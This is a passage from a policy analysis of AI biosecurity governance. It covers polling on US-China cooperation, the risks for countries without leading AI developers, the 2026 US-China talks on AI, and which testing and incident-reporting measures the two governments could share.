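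Other polls suggest that wording alone does not explain NTI's results. In an April survey described in Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, most voters chose stricter rules even if the country might lose its lead. Kafura (2026), in *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*, found that more than half of Americans favour cooperation and engagement with China in general. In a poll of Republican voters by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, 77% wanted the United States and China to negotiate rules to stop terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, though the mention of terrorists surely raised support.

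Judging by the polls, an American president could probably negotiate on this subject without angering most voters. The polls don't show whether voters would rather have strict American rules now or common rules later, because pollsters asked about cooperation but not about which should come first. A voter could easily want both. The polls also don't measure opinion in China.

### Countries that bear the risk but build no leading models

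A pandemic would reach countries that had no part in building the model or setting its tests. NTI's *Exploring AI-Biosecurity Governance in the Global South* argues that many of them would suffer more than the countries with leading developers, because their health systems and biosecurity are weaker. Of the 141 countries it assessed, 27% had a national AI strategy, and none of those strategies dealt with biosecurity. The count predates the 2025 Paris summit, so some countries may have added biosecurity to their strategies since.

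These countries can do little about the risk through their own AI laws, so NTI wants them to press for risk assessments and comprehensive rules where developers build the models. It also recommends that they screen synthetic DNA, improve public health and put biosecurity into their own AI strategies. On this reasoning, a country without developers should favour stricter rules in leading countries first. A strict American or Chinese rule that covers all of a company's users would also protect people in Lagos, even before any treaty is agreed.

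But strict rules can keep useful tools from these countries. NTI wants them to make sure foreign rules don't hinder AI's use in health care and pandemic preparedness. A Lassa fever researcher in Nigeria, for example, may need a model's restricted functions more than most, but a list of vetted users could leave out their institution. Another shutdown like the one in June would cut off everyone abroad.

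A common standard doesn't automatically give countries without developers more say. If a few leading countries negotiate it among themselves, the rest receive a finished text, as they did from the nuclear suppliers. Even inside the Network, Kenyan researchers wrote test tasks that others ran and scored. China has long favoured including more countries. At its first government talks on AI with the United States, in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese officials wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). That would give every country a seat, but it could also bring the consensus rule that has held up the Biological Weapons Convention, and the process might then produce very little.

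People from these countries do speak for themselves in the expert forums. The AIxBio Global Forum's signatories include the Nigerian virologist Oyewale Tomori, Judith Chukwuebinim Okolo of Nigeria's biotechnology agency and researchers from India. An organisation based in Guinea and Switzerland endorsed INHR's recommendations. But they signed as individuals or associations, and most of the other signatories came from richer countries or China.

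Leading countries could address part of the complaint without slowing down. They could let foreign institutions qualify for vetted access on published terms and invite foreign scientists to help decide which abilities to test for. The London signatories also want governments to invest in detecting and containing outbreaks, especially in regions where biosecurity is weak. That would help against any pandemic, natural or not, and requires no agreement about AI models.

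### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

The talks that could matter most for biosecurity, those between the United States and China, have been mainly about AI in general. President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed talks on AI safety between the two countries that week. AI later became a new source of friction when American officials and companies accused Chinese firms of building their products by distilling American models, which Beijing denied.

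On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York to prepare for Xi's visit. According to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*, Bessent said they had agreed to set up a dialogue on AI, and that the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of national security incidents. American export controls were not on the agenda for the AI talks, which probably helped, because China had objected to American restrictions at the Geneva meeting two years earlier.

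The Washington summit ended on 25 September without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). That night the White House published a list of outcomes that included a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported the channel as an agreement between the two countries, but Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House's statements, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

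On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November, VOA (2026) reported that the incident mechanism was not yet working and that communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Three days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA found no mention of this in the written statements. The Chinese account was more general, with the state news agency Xinhua quoting Xi as wanting the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

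| Subject | In writing | What American officials said | In operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | White House list of September, not a signed agreement | It should identify common goals and threats | Senior officials have talked, but no result on biology is publicly known |
| Incident channel | The same list, with no clear definition of an incident | It would cover national security incidents | Not by mid-November |
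| Exchange of testing methods | No public text | They expected it to happen | No exchange is publicly known |
| Human control of military decisions | Missing from the written statements | The presidents agreed on it | A spoken understanding |

An exchange of best practices is also a limited commitment, because officials could describe how they choose tests and check graders without showing each other any biology questions or results. A fourth meeting between the presidents is expected in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put some of this in writing.

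In November the United States did sign an AI declaration with nine partners, including the United Kingdom, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, on protecting AI supply chains and preventing the theft or smuggling of sensitive technology. The State Department announced it four days before the Shenzhen meeting. Asked about the declaration, a Chinese spokesperson said that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings and dividing countries by ideology.

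### Why each side is suspicious

Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also said the technology needs care. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. An agreement limiting what American developers may release would therefore conflict with his stated policy, but an exchange of methods or warnings would not, because each government would still decide what to do with the information.

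Chinese officials worry instead about American motives. When American technology leaders called for slower AI development for the sake of safety, China's foreign ministry dismissed this as "fear-mongering". The suspicion is understandable, because a rule that slows everyone equally preserves the leader's lead, and the United States recommends caution while restricting China's access to advanced chips. If American officials presented a biological threshold together with such restrictions, Chinese officials could easily see it as another restriction.

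In NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*, Nathan Paxton, who works on biological policy there, argues that if Americans describe AI as immensely powerful while trying to lock China out of it, Chinese leaders may suspect them of wanting it for weapons, whatever reassurances they give. China might then reconsider its own intentions, and each country's defensive steps would look threatening to the other. This is a theory about how leaders think, and Paxton has no evidence that China has reacted this way. Still, it gives an American government that acts first a reason to publish the purpose of its rules and keep them separate from trade measures.

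The two governments share an interest in keeping biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. NTI and its Chinese partner built their statement around this interest, as the London signatories did with theirs. This focus lets both sides avoid the far harder question of secret state programmes. It also suits demonstrated cooperation, since each country wants to stop such groups anyway.

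In practice, though, the line between states and other groups is hard to draw. Paxton describes a September 2026 report in which Anthropic for the first time documented misuse of its models that could support the development of biological weapons. The company judged users' intent partly from technical signs, such as whether the work involved pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It also considered the user's country, the credibility of their institution and whether they had hidden their identity or location. If the American government used the new channel to report such a user at a Chinese institute, officials in Beijing might learn of a real danger. But they might also see the report as an accusation against a state laboratory, and suspect that the company had counted the user's nationality as evidence.

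### What these talks could make common

Test methods are the most promising of the five things that countries can harmonise. Officials have already mentioned them, and the working group that NTI and Concordia AI set up is comparing public methods. The governments could begin with a harmless test, as the Network did. They would probably not exchange biological questions. They may also withhold their best ways of eliciting a model's abilities, since these could help a rival improve its own models.

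Common reporting is also feasible if the two governments define an incident broadly enough. For biosecurity, useful incidents to report would include the theft of a dangerous model's weights and serious attempts at misuse that AI safeguards blocked. To avoid accusations, the first reports could describe the method of misuse and leave out the user's identity and country. This would still help the other country's developers block the same method, though it would not help police find the user.

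A shared threshold for restricting models is very unlikely soon, since neither government has published one of its own for biology. A threshold for informing each other would be easier to agree on. For example, each government could promise to tell the other when a developer in its territory finds that a model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon. This would apply the Paris experts' if-then idea to a response that places little burden on either government. The governments would still have to trust each other to report honestly, and a company might fear that the warning would draw attention to what its model can do.

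Joint legal duties on AI developers would face both Trump's opposition and Chinese suspicion. Joint rules on screening DNA orders are the exception because they would not set either country back in AI, though the United States would have to extend its rule beyond federal grantees and China would have to write one. Limits on publishing model weights would do more to reduce the part of the risk that American rules can't reach, but there is no public sign that the two governments have discussed them.

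Mutual recognition is the least likely, because both governments worry about theft and espionage. It is more realistic between the United States and allies such as the United Kingdom, whose institutes already test models together. But the British government would want some assurance that helping with testing would protect British users from another sudden shutdown.
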